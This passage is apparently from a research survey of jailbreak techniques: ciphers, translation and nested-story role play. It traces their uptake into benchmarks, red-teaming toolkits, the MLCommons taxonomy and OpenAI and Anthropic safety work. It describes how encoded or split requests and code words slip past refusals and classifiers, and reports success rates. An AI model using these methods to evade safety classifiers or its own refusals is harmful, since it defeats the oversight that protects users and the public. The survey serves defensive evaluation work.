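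*SALAD-Bench* did draw on multilingual research in another way. Li, Dong and colleagues took 230 of its ordinary test questions from a multilingual source, apparently the dataset of Deng and colleagues, but left out the translation that had made these requests an attack.

The omission from *JailbreakBench* follows from its stated aim of supporting adaptive attacks. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) cite both multilingual attack papers as related work but fault two earlier benchmarks for testing only static templates. They started with four attacks and invited others to submit more, so little can be inferred from the absence of a cipher attack in the starting set. The default limit of 150 tokens per answer would have handicapped DeepInception anyway, because a story with five layers would often be cut off before its characters reached the harmful content.

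One of the four starting attacks is a static template, the most popular prompt on a site where people shared jailbreaks. It worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so well known. The template is probably the role-play prompt that Deng and colleagues had combined with translation in 2023. If both are true, the multilingual paper's highest figures, unlike its lower ones for translation alone, depended on a prompt that OpenAI blocked within months.

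The five suites differ in which of the techniques they include mainly because their makers had different goals. Zhou and colleagues collected well-known attacks that they could build from shared parts, and Xie and colleagues looked for rewordings that ordinary users might try. Neither team required an attack to be strong, and none of the benchmarks that omitted the techniques had tested them and found them weak. Adoption in 2024 is therefore good evidence that researchers knew about the papers and could easily reuse their techniques, but poor evidence of how dangerous the attacks were.

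### What a module leaves behind

EasyJailbreak and SORRY-Bench both test the cipher attack on the same version of Vicuna 7B, and both teams credit the attack to the same paper. It succeeds on 28% of requests in EasyJailbreak and on between 1% and 5% in SORRY-Bench, depending on the cipher. On GPT-3.5, it succeeds on 80% in EasyJailbreak and at most 2% in SORRY-Bench.

EasyJailbreak and SORRY-Bench include different attacks under the name CipherChat. EasyJailbreak includes SelfCipher, which even a weak model can follow because it is in plain language, and combines all the results into a single score. SORRY-Bench includes only real codes and reports a score for each. The requests and judges also differ, and the GPT-3.5 versions may too, but those differences can hardly explain the gap between 2% and 80%. The CipherChat success rate from either suite therefore depends on which parts of the attack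 its programmers chose to include.

Yuan and colleagues measured comprehension separately from safety, but neither suite does. In a table of success rates, a model that declines a request in Atbash looks the same as one that replies with gibberish. This matters more as models improve, because a low score from 2024 may only mean that the model had not yet learned the cipher.

The controls were also dropped, including CipherChat's test of the unsafe examples in plain English. SORRY-Bench compares an encoded request inside CipherChat's template with a plain request that has no template. A few hundred more queries would have shown whether GPT-4o's rise from 30% to 46% in Caesar came from the cipher, the examples or both.

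Deng and colleagues had distinguished attackers from people who simply ask in their own language, but that distinction was lost when attack suites adopted translation as a technique. Judging by its numbers, EasyJailbreak appears to count an attack as successful if it works in any language. If so, it measures only the attacker's chances. SORRY-Bench scores each language separately, which is closer to what a Tamil speaker would experience.

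DeepInception lost the least, because the paper's method was already little more than a template with blanks. But once a developer has blocked that template, the module's success rate will be zero even if the model would still write the same material in a differently worded story.

A library can also be a source of new attacks. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) collected 20 reversible text transformations, including Caesar and Morse. Many did poorly alone, but trying each of the 20 in turn worked on far more requests than using any single one. A suite that runs four fixed ciphers and reports each score separately will miss most of that risk.

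## 2025 and 2026: red-teaming products and the MLCommons benchmark

A company that wants to test its chatbot before release usually runs a ready-made tool or looks up the underlying model's score on a public benchmark, rather than starting from research papers. By 2025, both the tools and the benchmarks included versions of the three techniques, often without the names of the people who first published them.

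### Which tools name the papers?

Credit is clearest in research toolkits. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit from China Telecom's AI institute with 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 kinds of judge, and uses it to test 14 models on 342 harmful requests. The attacks include DeepInception, Cipher and MultiLingual, and a separate module covers the techniques of Wei and colleagues. AISafetyLab, another research toolkit, has 13 attacks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) lists Cipher and DeepInception among them, and cites Yuan and colleagues for Cipher and Li and colleagues for DeepInception.

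The attacks' names suggest that they spread through the EasyJailbreak library, which had recipes called Cipher and MultiLingual. Yuan and colleagues had called their method CipherChat. Chen and colleagues compare their toolkit with EasyJailbreak, so they knew the library. If later builders took the attacks from it, they may also have taken its programmers' choices, such as combining four quite different ciphers under one name.

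Among products aimed at companies, those of the security firm Enkrypt AI list DeepInception, and the testing tool HackAgent lists CipherChat. NVIDIA's Auditor, which runs the open-source scanner garak, relies more on general categories. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* contains 30 tests. One is called "encoding", and another, "grandma", shares its name with a popular role play in which the chatbot speaks as the user's grandmother. None of the 30 names refers to CipherChat, DeepInception or translation.

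Three of NVIDIA's tests, AutoDANCached, GCGCached and TAPCached, are named after research attacks. TAP is an adaptive attack in which one model keeps rewriting prompts for another. The word "cached" suggests that the tool replays stored prompts instead of running each search again, which would turn adaptive attacks into static ones.

| Tool | What it offers | Source it names |
| --- | --- | --- |
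| AISafetyLab | Ciphers, nested stories | CipherChat and DeepInception |
| TeleAI-Safety | Ciphers, translation, nested stories | CipherChat, DeepInception and a multilingual attack |
| Enkrypt AI | Nested stories | DeepInception |
| HackAgent | Ciphers | CipherChat |
| aiXamine | Several techniques from *Jailbroken* | Wei and colleagues |
| garak | Low-resource languages | Yong and colleagues, at Brown University |
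| Promptfoo's vulnerability database | Low-resource languages | Yong and colleagues |
| NVIDIA Auditor, sample configuration | General encoding and role-play tests | None in the test names |

A tool that offers Morse code without naming Yuan and colleagues hasn't necessarily borrowed from them, since Barak's post and the encoding tests by Wei and colleagues came first. The borrowing would be clear if the tool also copied CipherChat's preparation, with its assigned role and encoded unsafe examples. NVIDIA's encoding test may have a different purpose from CipherChat. One of the test's two payloads is "xss", the usual abbreviation for a kind of malicious web code, so the test seems to draw as much on software security as on research on refusals.

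DeepInception is easier to trace because its nesting of stories within stories was new. If a tool offers a fixed template of this kind, the template probably came from Li and colleagues, directly or through a library.

### From named attacks to mechanisms

MLCommons also began with named attacks. In October 2025, Goel and colleagues published version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which tested 39 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download). They sent each model 1,200 harmful requests, first plainly and then as jailbreaks. The share of safe answers was an average of 19.8 percentage points lower for the jailbreaks.

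In their survey of known attacks, Goel and colleagues list DeepInception first among their examples of "scenario" attacks. They cite Yuan and colleagues for ciphers, and Deng and colleagues and Yong and colleagues for low-resource languages. They do not reveal whether the benchmark used any of these attacks. Their attack generator included role play and translation, but they decline to name the papers the attacks came from.

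This first classification was loose. An attack could belong to several classes at once, and Goel and colleagues listed TAP as a cipher attack, though it rewrites requests in ordinary language. In February 2026, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues replaced the classification with a stricter scheme in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. This was version 0.7, which reported no test results.

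Maple, Tapwal and colleagues make a good case against collecting named attacks. Famous styles such as role play crowd out less visible ones, and when the collection changes between releases, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a safer model or from easier attacks. MLCommons (2026) made a similar complaint about "ad hoc" testing when it announced the scheme. The scheme therefore sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model. It has four families, divided into eight categories and then into 17 "leaves", the narrowest classes. Each prompt must go into exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism.

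Here are the four families, with harmless examples based on the library chatbot that must not reveal how a novel ends:

| Family | How the prompt works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation | It changes the spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | "How does the n0vel end?" |
| Encoding Abuse | It hides the request in a code or a rigid format | The question in Base64, or as an empty field in a form |
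| Overt Carriers | It openly tells the model to drop its rules or play a role | A request to play a librarian who reveals endings |
| Composition & Ordering | It arranges harmless and forbidden parts within one message | A long account of a book club, with the question near the end |

#### Where the three techniques fall

Morse, Caesar, Atbash and ASCII belong under Encoding Abuse in *SoK* (2026), a survey that maps other groups' classifications onto its own. The subcategories there include one for ASCII, one for Base64 and similar obfuscation, and one for Unicode tricks such as invisible characters. None is named after Caesar or Morse, but both would fit under obfuscation.

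The complete CipherChat prompt is harder to classify. The ASCII version worked well only when the code and the unsafe examples appeared together, so neither mechanism dominates. In version 0.7, Maple and colleagues exclude prompts that combine techniques when none clearly dominates, so a strict reading would exclude CipherChat's most effective form. SelfCipher contains no code, so it would probably count as role play, in a different family from the other ciphers in the same paper.

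DeepInception could go in either of two families in version 0.7, which places role play under Overt Carriers and "scenario-based" scaffolding under Composition & Ordering. A story whose characters tell further stories is both. Other classifications also differ, as EasyJailbreak classes it as "human design" and Chen and colleagues call it a "semantic transformation". A cipher is widely recognised as a kind of encoding, but there is no such agreement on what makes a nested story work, which is consistent with the weak evidence for the original paper's explanation.

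Maple, Tapwal and colleagues exclude multilingual attacks such as translation from their scheme, along with several other kinds, to keep the tests controlled and reproducible. Yet their list of requirements names translation among the major types of attack that a classification should cover. The exclusion is a step back from version 0.5, so the benchmark can't detect weaker protection for people who simply ask in their own language.

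### Twelve secret attacks

Version 1.0, from October 2026, was the first complete run of the new method. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve existing attacks, with at least one in each of the eight categories. They publish the categories but share the attacks, prompts and code only with authorised auditors and researchers.

Their main reason is that developers could train on a known set of attacks and raise their scores without making their models safer in general. The training experiment in HarmBench supports this worry, since protection against one attack carried over only partly to different ones. Maple and colleagues also want to avoid helping attackers, particularly against open-weight models, which their makers cannot fix once people have downloaded them.

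The secrecy makes the category results hard to interpret. Twelve attacks across eight categories is one or two per category, so the encoding figure might come from Base64 alone, or from Morse code or invisible characters. Models differ greatly in how well they read these encodings. Other researchers can't check whether a result holds for the whole category or only for the attacks tested.

The way Maple and colleagues chose the attack settings may also put ciphers at a disadvantage. They tuned the attacks on one very large model, DeepSeek-R1, and two small ones, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. A cipher that only a strong model can read would fail on the two small models, so the tuning would probably select a simpler cipher that strong models have already learned to refuse. The filter in *SALAD-Bench* had a similar bias.

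The automatic judge is better suited to ciphers than earlier suites were, because it first checks whether an answer is in a code or an unusual format and decodes it if necessary. It then gives the answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most topics, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. This rule catches a story that condemns a crime while explaining how to commit it, which a simple check for refusals could miss.

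### What the benchmark found

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 topics. The systems gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the requests under attack. These figures exclude one of the twelve attacks, from a category called Content Framing & Deception, because the judge could not assess it properly. If DeepInception belongs in that category, version 1.0 has no results for attacks of its kind.

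The difference between the two rates is what MLCommons calls the resilience gap:

18.65 − 11.08 = 7.57 percentage points

The attacks made the three smaller systems much less safe but, on average, did not reduce the safety of the five larger ones. The smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, or about 63 in total. The average of 7.57 across all eight systems implies a total of about 61, so the five larger systems must have averaged roughly zero.

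The result for small models may be slightly inflated. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate the prompts for one attack and was also one of the three models used for tuning. Maple and colleagues found the overlap after the test and kept the model in. They calculate that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Possible causes include robustness, confusion, a habit of refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, misreadings by the judge and, if the differences are small, chance. A baseline from 264 requests has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way for a system near the average. These three results are poor evidence of good safety training until a test separates a model's reaction to the form of a jailbreak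 from its reaction to the harm in the request. Maple and colleagues may run such a test later.

#### Stories did better than codes

Role play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, more than any other category with reported results. Wrappers and schemas, which place a request inside a structured format, came next at 32.8%. ReNeLLM's unfinished tables and code would probably fall into this category. Encoding, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and the two kinds of perturbation all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests.

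From these results, it is fairly safe to conclude that role play in general still worked in 2026, though they don't show that DeepInception's particular template did. It is much less certain that ciphers had stopped working. As Maple and colleagues acknowledge, some models may have failed to read the codes. Others may have read and refused them, and both would lower the average. MLCommons withholds the results for each system by category, so outsiders can't separate the two.

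The attacks increased unsafe answers most on the topics that models normally refuse most reliably. The rate of unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% (three of 192) to 16.67%. For sexual content, where models were already much more permissive, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Under attack, the rate for every topic was between about 15% and 23%, so how reliably models refused a plain request was little guide to how they would respond to the same request in disguise.

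#### How far to trust the judge

On human-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of answers even if all were safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. The labelled set must have contained harder cases than the benchmark did, perhaps because it had fewer plain refusals. The judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown, so nobody can correct the headline figures for it.

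Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They also warn against reading the fall from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0 as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The gap of about 21 points for the smaller systems is close to the version 0.5 result.

### Why a paper's influence becomes harder to see

When a library has a module called DeepInception, anyone can tell where it came from. Sorting attacks by mechanism removes that link, even if nothing is kept secret. The encoding family includes Barak's post about Morse code, the Base64 tests by Wei and colleagues, CipherChat and many later variants, so a result for the family can't be credited to any one of them. Sorting by mechanism also splits single papers, since CipherChat's codes and SelfCipher would end up in different families. *SoK* then sorts the MLCommons leaves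 again, dividing those for encoding among types such as ASCII art, spacing changes and invisible characters, which makes each test harder to trace to the paper behind it.

Because the twelve attacks are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they include CipherChat, DeepInception or both. Counting only the tools that name the papers will therefore underestimate their use, but counting every encoding or role-play test will credit the papers with ideas that were already circulating.

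In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues don't cite DeepInception, XSafety, or the paper by Deng and colleagues. They cite CipherChat once, when they suggest that encoding attacks may have scored low because some models couldn't read the codes. That explanation is CipherChat's only visible contribution to the benchmark, and it rests more on the paper's readability tests than on its success rates.

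## What developers' safety reports say about these attacks, 2023 to 2026

MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, but developers publish accounts of how they test and protect their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic are good companies to check, since the 2023 papers report attacks on models from both. A safety document from either company might cite one of those papers, report using its technique without crediting it, or do neither.

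OpenAI published its GPT-4 report before any of the papers came out. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was using a cipher attack to demonstrate a new kind of safety training.

### OpenAI: decode the request, then check the policy

OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of deliberative alignment opens with an example of a request encoded in ROT13. A user asks o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, how to take payments that the police can't trace, and tells it to reply in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, compares it with OpenAI's policy and concludes that the encoding is probably a trick. It then refuses in one sentence.

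Wei and colleagues guessed in 2023 that GPT-5 might be able to read ROT13, which mostly confused GPT-4. OpenAI's models could read it before GPT-5 came out, and in this case reading the cipher helped o1 refuse. But OpenAI chose the example, and a single refusal doesn't show how often o1 refuses encoded requests. Boaz Barak, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, had recommended Morse code for jailbreaking GPT-4 in a Twitter post in March 2023.

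The training starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful, but without any safety data. OpenAI gives this model a prompt and the relevant policy text, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. If the policy forbids revealing how a novel ends, for example, the model might reason that the user wants the ending, that the rule covers this, and that it should decline. A second model, which is also given the policy, filters the results.

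OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. Because the rules are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn them to produce reasoning that refers to them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the policy.

OpenAI says this should work better than ordinary safety training because the model has time to think about a difficult request and learns the rules directly instead of guessing them from examples. The approach probably also helps against ciphers for another reason, which OpenAI doesn't give. Once the model has decoded a request, its reasoning contains the plain English version, and safety training is usually strongest in plain English. Wang and colleagues' instruction to ChatGPT to think in English may have helped for the same reason.

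The announcement reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the training data. If that includes encoded requests, it would address CipherChat's criticism of safety training. But the announcement gives no separate figures for encoded requests and doesn't mention whether the training included any. The refusal in the ROT13 example could come from general reasoning about policy, practice with ciphers, or both.

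OpenAI made broader claims in its safety reports on the same models. An early version of its *o1 System Card* calls them the company's most robust to date on its hardest jailbreak tests. The December version (2024) says o1 resists known jailbreaks because it reasons about policy.

Outside researchers found this reasoning unreliable. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) reports that o1 did not consider safety on every request and that its reasoning sometimes became confused and bypassed the safety rules. These problems were worse when prompts disguised requests as mathematics. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without this training, so attackers could be expected to come up with new ones aimed at the reasoning. CipherChat is a clear example of the older jailbreaks, because Yuan and colleagues built its role instruction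 and unsafe examples around models that answered at once.

### Anthropic: train a classifier to spot the code

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's best-documented response, which uses two separate classifier models to monitor the chatbot. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

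The training data comes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each item. Anthropic then expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and combining these changes.

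This is close to the remedy Yuan and colleagues had proposed for ciphers, except that Anthropic applied it to the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues don't state that Claude itself had the same training. Developers had used fine-tuning for Claude and Meta's Llama 3, but Sharma and colleagues preferred classifiers to more of it because, in their early experiments, training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

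Anthropic also trains the input classifier to block prompts that try to "establish coded communication". That description closely fits CipherChat, which starts by teaching the model a cipher. A classifier could reject the prompt because of that lesson, even if it couldn't decode the request at the end. It might also catch SelfCipher, which announces a code but doesn't use one. Blocking the set-up partly addresses a problem that worried Wei and colleagues, that a filter may be too weak to read what the main model can read. It wouldn't help if an attacker sent only the encoded request to a model that already knew the cipher. Sharma and colleagues don't report a test of CipherChat by name, so whether the classifier would block it is unknown.

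Anthropic built the classifiers only to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would let through most of the requests in AdvBench. Even a perfect result would not show how Claude responds to an encoded request about fraud.

#### Testing with people and with programs

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its weapons questions. Participants tried encodings, role play and many other methods. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The most successful reports relied mainly on rewording questions to sound innocent and on getting very long answers, which earned points from the automatic grader. The early version was far too strict for real use, because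 it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

The researchers then trained a more lenient version and tested it automatically. They built their attacks from techniques in earlier research, discoveries by their own testers, and text transformations that included ciphers and translation. They discarded every prompt that failed on a model without safety training, so at least one model could interpret each disguised prompt they kept. EasyJailbreak and SORRY-Bench don't filter prompts this way.

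The main test included only 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. With only its safety training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them. Adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95%, but also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

The 14% means that in January 2025, more than a year after the three techniques appeared, a leading model on its own still failed to refuse most of the disguised requests in this collection, although the collection was hard and covered a single topic. CipherChat left open whether training on some disguises protects against others. For these classifiers it largely did, as the 95% shows, and adding more kinds of transformation to the training data generally improved the results.

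This is better evidence for the 2023 remedy than anything in the original papers. It isn't conclusive for ciphers, because the main results average all the techniques together, which could mask a weak result on ciphers. Some of the new transformations may also have resembled the old ones.

### Reading the question and answer together

When separate classifiers check the prompt and the answer, a user can exploit the gap between them with a code. Suppose a library chatbot must not reveal a novel's ending, and a reader tells it to refer to each character as a flower. If the chatbot replies that the tulip did it, a classifier that sees only the answer can't detect that the chatbot has given away the ending.

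*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic closed this gap by replacing the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer alongside the prompt. The paper also confirms that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers. This training helped with requests that attackers had broken into pieces, because a chatbot often reassembled them in a form that looked like a cipher.

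Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and two in the new one in 226,000. The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small enough that the drop could be chance. At the old rate, testers would find about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. A later version built for everyday use provides stronger evidence. In more than 1,700 hours, testers found no attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, and that version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

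Disguises also worsen the answers an attacker gets. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. It scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer. An attacker who got past the classifiers that way would have received much worse answers than an ordinary user. Anthropic's researchers were already worried that better attacks would reduce answer quality less, and four months later their colleagues measured how quickly this loss was shrinking.

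### May 2026: how much ability survives a jailbreak

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from expert testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 of them used ciphers. They applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks and tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If a model normally gets a share a of the questions right and gets a share a′ right under a jailbreak, its loss is

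(a − a′) / a

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance, while Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as it could, lost 7.7%. These are relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 45% counts as 25%. In percentage points, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1. The gap looks wider in relative terms because Haiku's normal score was lower.

Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question, one of which had the model decode the text before answering, and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so the figures reflect an attacker who puts some effort into the prompt. Losses were larger on questions that required reasoning. Across all the models, they averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended most on recalling facts.

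#### What it means for CipherChat's claim

Yuan and colleagues had argued that more capable models are more exposed to cipher attacks because they understand ciphers better. There is now strong evidence, at least for Claude, that more capable models do understand ciphers better. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models and found that successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79, where 1 would be perfect). The accuracy lost under complex ciphers shrank gradually as the models became more capable.

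CipherChat's small test with harmless instructions had suggested the same result. Zhu and colleagues found that it held with harder questions and far more ciphers. Their headline averages also include nine jailbreaks that don't use a cipher, so the 7.7% figure for Opus 4.6 does not isolate the performance loss from ciphers.

The study does not support the part about exposure, because it measured how much ability the models retained, not whether they would comply. The questions were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them. Zhu and colleagues say they studied the loss of ability separately from whether a jailbreak works, and they note that most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Opus 4.6 might refuse every harmful request in Morse code and still lose almost no ability on harmless ones.

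The study suggests that a successful attack is likely to do more harm now than in 2023, when encoded answers were often garbled and developers could take some comfort from that. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on garbled answers when they argue that a model is safe. They tested only Claude models, and they assume that encoding degrades answers to harmless biology questions about as much as answers to dangerous ones. Even so, their advice seems right, because a safety argument shouldn't depend on a weakness that shrinks as models improve.

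### September 2026: attacks written by other models

By GPT-6, OpenAI had moved away from lists of human techniques. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests, both using attacks written by programs. The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI got these prompts by telling attacker models, including GPT-Red, to find ones that would break earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which is a sensible check on whether the protection carries over to unfamiliar attackers.

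Astra refused at high rates, and its predecessors at lower ones. OpenAI points out that the test design partly explains the difference, since the attackers had targeted the older models. Prompts that broke GPT-5.5 were selected for that reason, whether or not they would work against Astra.

In the second test, attackers adapt over several turns, and Astra counts as safe only if it resists all n attempts. This is a much stricter measure than the single-attempt success rates of 2023. Astra did better on it than earlier models, against attackers quite unlike those in its training.

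OpenAI ran both tests on the model without its production safeguards, so they measure Astra's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes trained refusals as one layer of a system that also includes classifiers and later detection of abuse. For GPT-5.6, the company had added classifiers that detect cyberabuse from the model's internal activity. Such classifiers might handle ciphers well, because they could respond to the model's representation of the meaning instead of to the encoded text. OpenAI doesn't make that claim, and it would need testing.

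A model-written attack may well contain a cipher, a translation or a story inside a story, but the section on jailbreaks doesn't separate results by technique. Anthropic's overall figures have the same limitation. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and few refusals of harmless ones. A weakness confined to Zulu or the Caesar cipher would barely change the overall rate of harmless responses.

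### Who gets the credit?

Sorted by date, the documents give very little credit to the papers of 2023:

| Document | Ciphers | Translation | Nested stories | 2023 papers on the three techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, deliberative alignment announcement, December 2024 | One ROT13 example | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None named |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | Used in tests | Used in training and tests | Role play by human testers | None cited |
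| Zhu and colleagues, May 2026 | 19 of 28 jailbreaks | Not in the catalogue | Not in the catalogue | CipherChat cited |
| OpenAI, jailbreak section for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None cited |

CipherChat is the only one of the papers to receive credit, in a research paper rather than a system card. Zhu and colleagues cite it as the source of three of their jailbreaks, which use Morse code, ASCII and a form of ROT13. This gives CipherChat too much credit for Morse code and ROT13, which others had tried first. The credit is best supported for the ASCII attack, which gives the model the role of a decoder, much as CipherChat did.

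The missing citations are weak evidence that a paper had no influence. Announcements on company websites seldom have full reference lists, and OpenAI's example would be familiar to anyone who had followed jailbreaks since 2023. Sharma and colleagues have a long reference list, but it also omits Wei and colleagues, whose explanation of jailbreaks is more widely known than any of the three techniques. For attacks from the literature, they cite collections such as HarmBench instead of each original source. They also withhold some details of the system for security reasons.

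Developers and outside testers can treat translation as a way to disguise a dangerous request or as ordinary use of another language. Sharma and colleagues treat it as a disguise, translating training examples so that the classifiers will recognise a dangerous request in any language. Their grader can mark an answer written in French, but their main results give no separate rate for translated requests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation of seven models, ranks them on multilingual safety separately from their resistance to jailbreaks. This separates ordinary speakers of a language from attackers, as Deng and colleagues had done. A developer that trains only against translation as a disguise may never find out how its model responds to those speakers.

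DeepInception has left the faintest trace, because its method is hard to tell apart from role play once a document stops naming individual attacks.

Only five of the 19 ciphers in the study by Zhu and colleagues came from academic papers, three credited to CipherChat and two to Wei and colleagues. Outside testers supplied the other 14, so people who attack these systems for money or as a profession were still inventing codes years after the published ones had become familiar. This is partly because attackers in 2023 used codes to get around the chatbot's own refusals, while attackers in 2026 also need to hide the request from a classifier, which requires a code that the chatbot can read and the classifier can't.

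## Re-tests on newer models, 2025 and 2026

Developers mostly report one combined rate for all their attacks, so only outside tests can show how a particular technique performs on newer models. Several teams published such tests in 2026. The results are clearest for nested stories because DeepInception, which uses them, is a fixed template that anyone can rerun word for word.

### DeepInception drops to zero on GPT-5.1

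*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automated turning a published attack into a library module. One AI model reads the paper and plans the code, another writes it, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line and sends back corrections. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack, with no human help.

The team rebuilt 30 attacks and first ran each one as closely as possible to the conditions in its original paper. The new success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, some higher and some lower. DeepInception was among the simplest to rebuild. Its core takes 18 lines of code, and the first version passed the checking model's review.

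On GPT-4, the rebuilt DeepInception scored 42.0%, against 41.6% in the original paper, which is good evidence that the code is faithful. The paper's figure was an average harm score in which a refusal counted as 20%, so the match doesn't show that the attack worked on 42% of requests. The rebuilt ReNeLLM scored 72.4% on GPT-4, well above the rates in its own paper and in EasyJailbreak.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models under one set of conditions, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. This time the judge simply decided whether each attack had succeeded. The results for three of the models show how much they differ:

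| Target | Average over 30 attacks | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% to 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% to 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% to 82% |

Like every attack tested, DeepInception reached at least 50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it scored 0% on GPT-5.1. The code, requests and judge were the same for both models, so the drop reflects a real difference between them. The zero means only that the judge found no successful answer. GPT-5.1 may have refused some requests and written harmless stories for others.

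#### Is it the template or the technique?

These results support calling DeepInception "patched" on GPT-5.1 only in the narrowest sense, that the exact published prompt no longer works. OpenAI could have achieved that by training on the template, which has been public since 2023.

GPT-5.1 also seems to have become better at resisting at least some scenarios that it had never seen. TAP, an adaptive attack, scored 0% on it too. Fang and colleagues put TAP in the same class as DeepInception, attacks that wrap the request in a scenario, and TAP has no fixed wording that a developer could add to the training data.

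But RTS, a newer nested attack, succeeded on 51.1% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that completely stopped half of the 30 attacks. RTS places the request inside a crime report and asks the model to analyse the report and add to it. In the MLCommons tests of October 2026, role play and templates also drew more unsafe answers than any other reported category. Nested-scenario attacks are not patched across current models, even if one of them no longer works on GPT-5.1.

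Someone could test the remaining question directly, with little effort, by writing a new story with the same layers but different wording and running it alongside the original on GPT-5.1. If only the new story worked, OpenAI would have blocked little more than a template. Fang and colleagues aimed to reproduce attacks faithfully, so they had no reason to change the wording.

#### JailMeter's wider set of models

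*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. The attacks included DeepInception but not CipherChat or translation. The closest to a cipher was CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request.

Success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. For the adaptive attacks, some of this decline may be an artefact of how the prompts were generated. To save money, the team used Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini wherever an attack needed a target or helper model, and prompts fitted to one model often work less well on another. DeepInception doesn't fit its prompts to a model, so its results don't have this problem.

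Huang and colleagues also found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models failed to follow complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies. This is a minor problem for nested stories, which most chatbots can follow, but it is the main difficulty for ciphers.

### Ciphers: two kinds of low score

The strongest evidence that familiar codes have stopped working comes from Franco's (2026) study of Anthropic's models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. He used HackAgent, a tool made by the security laboratory of his employer, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

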